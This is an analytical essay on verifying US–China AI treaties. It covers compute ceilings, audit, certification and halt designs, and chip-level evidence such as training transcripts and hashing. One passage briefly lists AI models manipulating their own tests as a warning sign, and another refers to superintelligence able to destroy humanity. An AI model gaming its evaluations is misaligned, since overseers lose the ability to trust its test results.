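Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction made American officials suspicious. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq verifiably disarmed and the United States left it alone, but they went to war in 2003.

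The trade-off also affected which weapons governments limited. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Agreements on armies and air forces failed, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. Most Cold War deals also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

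Frontier AI has most of the features that make the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets severe. Coe and Vaynman expect that inspections must be more intrusive when an activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work. Large data centres are easy to see, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools. Tools that reveal those computations could also expose model weights, training methods or military work.

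The trade-off is also milder when private companies run the sites and few state secrets are nearby. Some American data centres fit this description, but Harack and colleagues assume that treaties might also have to cover sensitive military and intelligence uses. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state could declare certain buildings for civilian training only and admit inspectors there, but its military buildings would remain uninspected.

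Technology might also weaken the trade-off. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing anything else. An inspector could in principle learn that a training run stayed within a limit and nothing else about it. Coe and Vaynman's theory would then predict more deals. But the methods would have to work well on AI chips, and using them for the most sensitive computations would require heavy investment in security.

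### From a broad goal to a checkable claim

Avoiding dangerous AI is a reasonable goal, but it is useless as a rule because two governments could disagree forever about whether a model is dangerous. Negotiators would have to replace it with a narrower claim that evidence can show to be true or false. Shih and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper has American, Chinese and British contributors, treat this step as a necessary part of verification.

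| Broad goal | Checkable claim | What the claim misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody trains a dangerously powerful model | No training run at this declared facility exceeds an agreed number of FLOP | Better algorithms, and runs elsewhere |
| Companies rely only on safe models | Every model running on these chips has passed a set of agreed tests | Dangers that the tests do not cover |
| Developers use safe training methods | This training run follows the code and data that both sides approved | Flaws in the approved method |

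*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training compute as a stand-in for judging whether a system is safe. It suggests that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe, but researchers understand AI safety too poorly for that. Inspectors can check a compute limit without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

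Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* includes the claims about tested models and approved training. Amodo is building verification tools, so it has an interest in demand for them. A claim about tested models would matter especially for AI systems that a company uses for its own research, since outsiders never see them. The checker only has to confirm that the model on the chips is the one that passed the tests, and does not need a copy of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* extends the idea to lists of approved models and banned uses.

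Narrower claims are easier to check but guarantee less. It is much easier to verify that a named facility did something permitted than that nobody in a country did something forbidden, because the second claim requires a search for undeclared sites that inspectors can never fully complete.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. One such claim could be that every model on a group of chips has passed the agreed tests.

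Oversight relies on inspectors or auditors who read records, interview engineers and watch tests. They can notice things that nobody thought to measure, but a determined company can mislead them, and they may leak its secrets. The United Nations' 2025 brief on verifying frontier AI includes protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company doesn't show inspectors. It also warns that companies' self-reports can't replace outside checks.

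With proof, the developer supplies evidence that is very hard to fake. It might publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model and later show mathematically that the model in use matches it, without revealing the weights. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues for this kind of evidence and for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. It is mildly encouraging that a Chinese scholar and American engineers want similar tools. But a proof covers only the information someone provides, so a perfect record of 9,000 chips would not show what the company does with another 1,000 in a different building.

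Infrastructure-based verification takes its evidence from the chips and data centres. Both sides might install a device that records traffic between the chips, or seal equipment so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. These measures can show that a proof covers all the chips in a facility, but people still have to inspect the devices. An agreement would probably need people, proofs and infrastructure together.

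### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues sorted possible AI agreements by how well states could verify them in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
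| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can't yet verify most of the agreements that would restrain an AI race. Weapons are the hardest to verify because they move around and armies will not let rivals examine them.

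Harack and colleagues describe one scheme in which states would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in their data centres and jointly build another data centre whose hardware and software both sides had checked. This shared site would analyse the secret records and release only the verdict. According to the study, the scheme needs large investments but no speculative advances in technology, and the five-year period starts when governments make those investments. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

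Tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready to deploy in early December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. If he is right, verification technology mainly affects how much states would have to give up to stop AI training, and has less effect on whether they can stop it.

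That is a good argument for preparing before anyone wants a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, recommends developing affordable hardware checks that protect secrets. It also recommends starting early with an incomplete verification system, backed by legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

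### Do rivals need to trust each other?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but says a pact only needs to make cheating detectable and the consequences serious enough to deter it. This is the condition on G, L and p in words. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. The U.S. and China would not have to agree about censorship or military AI, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems.

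Wagman would also have governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in compute. If these signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or stop. Agreeing in advance would help with the timing condition, because governments would not have to start negotiating after the warning signs appeared.

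The US defence think tank NIPP (2026) takes the opposing view that it is naive to expect hostile states to limit the capabilities they consider most important to their goals. It adds that the US tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the arms control process. If so, L is small in practice whatever the treaty provides, and detecting violations achieves little.

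The history of arms control partly supports both NIPP's view and Wagman's. Agreements are rare, as Coe and Vaynman stress, which fits NIPP's view better. But the great powers limited large warships between the wars, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles once they judged that the inspections would reveal little else. Rivals can therefore agree to limit important weapons, but their agreements depend on what each side can see and what the inspections expose. Domestic politics can matter too. Vaynman's later book, as New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises it, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to a deal.

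A Carnegie Endowment publication (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the United States and China probably cannot make binding agreements "with real teeth" at present and that each should improve AI safety on its own track. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) likewise argues that Washington has a security interest in cooperating on safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Parallel steps avoid the verification problem because neither side gives anything up in return for the other's promise. For the same reason, they do little to reduce the competitive pressure that the employees described in July.

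Wagman is right that trust is unnecessary in principle, but her pact would require verification that is hard to do. A rival might detect a jump in compute from outside by watching chip purchases and power use. But it could not tell from outside how much of the research at OpenAI or DeepSeek is now done by AI alone, which would be the most important warning sign if AI has begun to build its successors.

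## How would the proposed treaties divide duties between states and companies?

Wagman's pact would stop specified AI work once agreed warning signs appeared. It would need someone to watch for the signs and someone with the power to order the stop, and three published designs give those jobs to different people. All three put the international duties on states, but they differ in how far foreign officials could deal directly with companies instead of going through their governments.

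### Audits above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a developer that wants to train a model above a compute threshold must undergo audits of the model and of the company's information security and risk management. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A company that kept satisfying the auditors could keep building larger models.

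One proposal in the review would leave routine, low-risk auditing tests to private firms, which can handle large numbers of them. Government auditors with security clearances would do the tests that require access to a model's inner workings.

Much of the division depends on who bears the burden of proof about a model's safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He wants tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer show that its model is safe, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Today's tests are immature, so the evidence on most frontier models is probably inconclusive, and these models would be stopped only if the burden fell on the developer.

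It also matters whether the network can overrule a developer's own government. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so American officials would do most of the testing on OpenAI's models and other institutes would rely on their results. If the network could pause OpenAI over American objections, the US Senate would probably refuse to ratify the treaty. Without that power, the network could only advise the US government, which would decide whether to order a pause.

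### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess national regulators and normally leave the assessment of frontier companies entirely to them, as in civil aviation.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Each would write them into national law and set up a regulator, and the IAIO would assess both the law and the regulator before certifying the country. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

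Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that a country might have to require:

- A licence for each model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developer tells the regulator in advance how it will train the model, on what data and with which hardware, and the developer or a third party assesses the risks.
- A licence for each company that trains large models, which depends on its security and its record of following the rules.
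- A licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The operator must account for every chip it buys, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The data centre licence makes one company check up on another, which could help a regulator with few staff. It is less useful when the developer owns the data centre.

Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each would rather leave it to others. The certification scheme can avoid this by making the import ban a condition of certification. A violator then loses access by default, and other governments have to act to keep it in. Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left. It would probably work well against a small country, but it is hard to imagine Japan banning every product built with American AI because the American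 regulator had failed an assessment.

Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to impose penalties themselves. The IAIO might not need a treaty. It could be a non-profit organisation like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, and rely on national trade laws for enforcement. The scheme does not cover AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

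### Halting the race to superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) proposed the most drastic design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

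The draft forbids training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs approval and may use only methods on an approved list. The draft also restricts work on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

Each state would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days, and update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. The commentary suggests that the US government could take property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

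An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. The two countries would also have inspectors all over the world. A French university with 32 H100s, for example, could not start a training run lasting more than about nine days until an American and a Chinese inspector had both come to the site and approved the run in writing.

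Regulating companies through states can be awkward, as in Taiwan's case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership of any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

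### Who does what

In this table, "implied" marks an entry that follows from the design without being an explicit rule.

| Job | Audit treaty | Certification scheme | Halt agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declares | Developers above the threshold (implied) | Developers and data centres, to their regulator | States, to the technical body |
| Licenses or approves | AI security institutes, on the basis of audits (implied) | National regulators | American and Chinese inspectors |
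| Inspects | Auditors, under the network of institutes | Regulators inspect companies, and the IAIO assesses states | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Pays | Governments, through their institutes (implied) | Each government for its own regulator (implied) | Members of the Executive Council |
| Can order a stop | The network of institutes | National regulators, by withholding a licence | The technical body, subject to a veto |

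A company would have similar duties under all three proposals. It would report its plans, open its records and stop when told to. But an American company would deal mainly with American officials under the certification scheme, while under the halt agreement it would have a Chinese inspector on site.

Under the halt agreement, the two council members would pay the whole regular budget, so the inspectorate would be even more exposed to late payment than the OPCW.

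### How much training would each proposal allow?

The proposals can set very different rules for the same amount of compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need a licence under the certification scheme but would be breaking the law under the halt agreement.

Three other proposals from 2025 also set a ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues put it at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both put it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how many H100s could reach each ceiling in a month, using the same assumptions as the earlier calculation. The controls in the last three rows come from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

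| Proposal | Ceiling in FLOP | H100s needed for a month | Controls below the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 | Approval from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 | Licences built into chip software, and checks on customers who rent compute |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,000,000 | Licences for developers or users, and approval before training |
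| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,000,000 | Licences for developers or users, and approval before training |

Some proposals would let an international laboratory train models that companies could not, a middle option between licensing and a ban. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint laboratory could train models using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could use more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

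Developers had already passed the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the ceiling. Since those models are already in circulation, the draft sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of existing models.

Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and because algorithms may improve. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of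 about seven.

This is the main argument for restricting research as well as training, and I think it is strong if the aim is to stop progress for decades. A ceiling without research limits would only slow progress, and governments would have to keep lowering it until it covered ordinary computers.

Ceilings on training also don't control how people use finished models, a weakness that has become more pressing. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up work on superintelligence. They wrote that once models could, a treaty would have to control their use too, which would require more invasive checks. If the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were right about how close automated AI research could be, the draft may already need stricter rules.

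### One duty, from treaty to data centre

Article IV of the halt agreement would affect companies through states, by requiring each state to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before the run starts.

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the ceiling. It has 500 H100s in a declared facility and expects them to average 40% of top speed, so the run will take about 29 days.

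Under the treaty article, the United States must give the technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. This duty falls on the government, which has none of this information until the company provides it.

To comply with the draft treaty, Congress has to make it an offence for a company to start a training run covered by the treaty without telling a regulator. The treaty counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. If Congress counted only the initial training, a company could legally carry out a large fine-tuning run without telling the regulator, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

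The regulator licenses a specific run on 500 specified chips, using specified methods. The company may make small changes that the technical body has approved in advance, but must report them. A regulator with too few engineers might approve whatever the company filed, especially if the company knew far more about the methods than the officials did.

The company logs 500 chips running for 29 days, or 348,000 chip-hours. At 40% of top speed, the chips would perform the declared 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But if they averaged 55%, they performed about 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The undeclared difference is about 19 times the amount at which training needs approval, yet the log of chip-hours would be the same. Inspectors would therefore need evidence of what the chips did as well as how long they ran.

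American and Chinese inspectors read the code at the facility and check it against the list of approved methods. Both must approve before training begins, and neither may take away storage devices or data. The technical body can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its behaviour is worrying. The draft does not limit an inspector's grounds for withholding approval, so a Chinese inspector could block an American run for commercial reasons. The United States could do the same to Chinese companies, which might deter both countries from blocking each other's runs or might halt all approvals.

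None of these steps would catch the company if it trained the model in a building that it had never declared.

If the American regulator discovers that the company has exceeded its licence, the United States must stop the run and report it to the technical body. The company has broken American law, but the government has done what the treaty requires after a violation. If the regulator keeps quiet to protect the company, the government has breached the treaty.

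### What happens after a breach?

Companies would face penalties mainly under national law. The halt agreement would require each state to punish prohibited research severely enough to deter it, and the commentary cites the fines and prison terms in America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act. It also raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Under the certification scheme, a company could lose its licence. Trager and colleagues also want new liability laws, because American law makes it hard for victims of many potential AI harms even to bring a case.

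A state that broke the certification rules would lose its certificate and the trade that depended on it. The draft halt agreement's procedure is faster and much harsher. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

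The council's need for consensus is a serious problem because the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no single state can block a challenge inspection. In a dispute between the two main parties, the halt agreement would leave them few options between filing a complaint and acting unilaterally.

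Scher and colleagues present Protective Actions as a last resort. A state that uses them must publicly name its target and the conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that, whatever the treaty said, governments would attack a project they saw as a mortal threat, so clear rules would improve deterrence and limit abuse.

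That argument works better for rogue projects in weak states than for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would very likely treat a Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia as an attack, whatever it had signed. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one happens. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to tolerate a strike.

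### How the agreements would end

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that named the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The treaties mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal has been met. An AI agreement has more need of a rule for ending once its goal is met, because its members would give up potential benefits for as long as it lasted.

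A condition for relaxing the limits should track the actual risk, even when companies have a financial stake in the answer. Finke ranks this above preserving each state's freedom to decide, making the condition easy to verify, and following precedent. No option does well on all four criteria. A fixed term is easy to verify, but companies could prepare for its expiry and lobby against renewal. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently and resent being bound by the council's view.

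Finke recommends combining limits that last for a fixed period with an organisation, founded at the start, that would then set the conditions under which development could safely resume. This leaves the hardest question, what those conditions should be, to people who should know more. But governments would have to accept the restrictions before knowing what would lift them.

The halt agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting the limits when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, and when strong controls on misuse are in place.

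Both designs would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances, but on very different terms. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

Scher and colleagues would make a state wait twelve months before leaving the treaty, and in that time it would have to remove or disable all its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. These rules are meant to stop a country from joining, building up its chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leaving to race ahead. But the United States would have to dismantle much of its AI industry to leave, and a government that believed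 its supreme interests were at stake would probably break the rule and keep its chips.

The paper accepts that North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how weak exit rules can be. It mentions physical alternatives, such as switches that let each country disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. Finke assumes that no such devices are available, which is the safer assumption for now.

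If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention still lets a party leave if all the others agree, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Under strict conditions, a party can also leave because of a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. For an AI treaty, Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

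A state's withdrawal from the treaty would not automatically free companies from their duties. The national law that implements the treaty stays in force until the legislature repeals it or it ends under its own terms.

### Benefits and national advantage

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, but argue that people could keep using today's models and that the technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. This would save some of the benefits. But the models the agreement would stop are general-purpose ones, which are useful partly because nobody has to predict what they will be good for.

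The disagreement is mostly about how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower. Someone who thinks it is one in a thousand could reasonably reject the halt and still support audits or certification, which let companies keep building larger models.

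The halt would also end the United States' lead, as its proponents admit. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want to include everyone, and argue that a lead in building something uncontrollable is worth nothing. That argument will not persuade American officials who expect to control it. Under the certification scheme, these officials would have to give up much less, because leading companies could stay ahead as long as their own regulator met the standard.

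### Secrets and state power

Trager and colleagues would have each government inspect its own frontier companies, partly to stop secrets from leaking. Some risk remains because the people who set the standards need to know the state of the art. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO would need to know before it could adjust its threshold, but the company's rivals might then find out too. The IAIO could follow the IAEA, which lets states show sensitive intelligence to the director general and a few staff. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though others would then have less reason to adopt it.

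The halt agreement exposes much more information. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, and inspectors from each would read the other's training code. The ban on taking data away would not stop an inspector from remembering a clever algorithm. The list of approved methods partly addresses this problem. If larger runs may use only methods that the technical body already knows, their code should reveal little that is both new and valuable. The training data and anything else on the same computers could still be sensitive.

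Critics also worry that governments would abuse the powers they gained. The halt agreement would put most AI chips in monitored buildings and let officials interview researchers and track where they work. Its authors estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing and tracking them would be feasible. Restrictions on research also raise questions about free speech. American law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

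Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit the new powers with narrow legal definitions, transparency and supervision by several countries. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is far off, citizens would live under surveillance for decades before the threat was close. The proposed supervision is also weak, because the United States and China could amend the agreement between themselves and bind every other party to the changes.

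### Could the leading companies write the rules?

Regulators need technical knowledge that the leading developers have, and those developers benefit from rules that their competitors find hard to meet. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. Under their scheme, the IAIO would write its standards in cooperation with companies, and two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The report does not necessarily reflect Microsoft's views, but their involvement shows how small the pool of expertise is.

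One proposal is to copy the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its general assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. This helps when members vote on a finished rule, but it helps less during drafting, when a few engineers from large companies may be the only people who understand what the rule would do.

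Compute thresholds partly protect small developers by exempting them, but a company that grows past the threshold still has to pay for audits and lawyers, which a much larger company can afford more easily. Under the audit treaty, if developers choose and pay their own private auditors, an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

A halt would favour incumbents because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling the large models they had already trained, while a new company could not legally train one of the same size. Freely downloadable models would limit this advantage, and the incumbents could not improve their own products much. To prevent a protected market, governments could control prices or require access to the existing models, but that would add economic regulation to a treaty written to prevent extinction.

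## How can the use of declared AI chips be checked?

The company in the earlier licensing example logged 348,000 chip-hours, which was consistent with both the run it had declared and a much larger one. To tell which run took place, an inspector needs evidence of what the chips computed, but that evidence must not reveal the company's model or training data.

For a known data centre, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three claims: the declared work took place, it obeyed the rules, and the chips did no other large job. Finding undeclared data centres takes other methods. A cheat would target whichever claim inspectors check least reliably, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check.

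### Matching the chips' records to the developer's

Many later proposals draw on the design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model). It works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses the chip and saves a copy of the part of the model it is holding. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that is practically unique to that copy but doesn't reveal it, and stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
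2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and versions of the model saved along the way. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one account of what happened.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
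4. For each hash on a chip, the developer says which transcript accounts for it.
5. The developer loads that transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes. It then repeats a few stretches of the training, starting from one saved version and checking that the result comes close to the next.
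6. The cluster checks the transcript against the rules, for instance a limit on total FLOP, and releases only the verdict.

The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could prepare for it. The match in step 5 can only be approximate because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make repetitions of the same computation diverge, even when no one cheats.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose training runs are limited to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a company that owns 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice that. Even at full speed, the half above the limit would keep about 3,800 chips busy for a month. If each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that inspectors need to check about 770 chips a year, or 63 a month, for a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end.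 If the limit were around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough. If it were the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, inspectors would need to check 24,300 a year, nearly a quarter of the company's stock.

Monitoring ten million chips worldwide for violations at the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP level would take about 232 inspectors, if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

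The transcript is the weak part of the design. Shavit knew of no proven way to detect a fake one, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. One partial remedy is to require developers to start every run from random numbers that a verifier can check, so that they can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Another is for developers to commit to their training data in advance, but in some kinds of reinforcement learning the model generates the data as it goes. That exception matters more now that developers do so much of their training this way.

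The records have other gaps because firms also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to record, and because many older chips lack the security features that the records depend on.

### How much work would inspectors re-run?

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat a sample. Suppose the developer divides its declared work into equal segments, and 1% of the records are false because the chips were doing something else at the time. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 of them are all genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

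1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The total number of segments hardly matters, provided it is much larger than 300. If there are 100,000, re-running 300 takes 0.3% of the original computing. As a rule of thumb, the number of segments to re-run for 95% confidence is about three divided by the false share, so inspectors would need roughly 3,000 to catch a false share of 0.1%.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

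- Inspectors choose at random, and the developer learns their choice only after it has committed to its records.
- A re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the chance of success drops to 78%, and inspectors need about 600 segments to get back to 95%.
- The records cover all of the chips' working time.
- A violation smaller than 1% is tolerable. In a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 1% is 10<sup>23</sup>, which is ten times the level at which the draft halt agreement would require approval.

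The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Re-running the declared work is good evidence that it happened, but verifiers also need a way to tell whether the chips had time for anything else.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | Evidence | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
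| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | An honest chip supplier, and hardware that resists tampering |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Access to the right connections, and data that inspectors can decrypt |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power use and other physical signals, combined with re-running | Knowing how much power honest work needs, and a trusted cluster |
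| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | People who know about the violation and dare to speak |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Accomplices who lie badly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Skilled agencies, and other states that believe them |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle support all the claims by itself, but combining layers helps because they fail in different ways. Suppose three layers each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. If any trick that defeats one layer also defeats another, the second of those layers adds nothing, and the figure rises to 9%. Two sensors from the same untrusted supplier are therefore much less useful than a sensor and a whistleblower.

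Verification layers that rely on people also help protect the technical layers. A government that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need engineers to design the attack and technicians to carry it out, and any of them might reveal it. Developing advanced AI can also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A small, closely watched team could keep a secret more easily, and fewer people will need to know as AI does more of the work.

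Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them at short notice. It is unclear how well they would work against a state that threatens its own citizens. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Letting AI auditors do the detailed questioning and then wiping their memory could limit what inspectors learn about a company's secrets. In 2025, nobody knew when AI systems would be reliable enough for this.

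Cameras only supplement the six layers. Most data centres already have cameras, which can show that nobody has swapped a chip or opened a sealed sensor, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

### Evidence from inside the chip

A chip can give the most direct evidence of how it is used, because it handles the actual code and data. Two existing features could together let a chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular model. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties feed secret data to an agreed program without seeing one another's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, to run safety tests privately.

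The pilot didn't have to withstand a hostile government. Under a treaty, the operator would have the chip in its own building for years, and the chip's maker might help it tamper with the chip. The US and China would each have to trust records from chips designed by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

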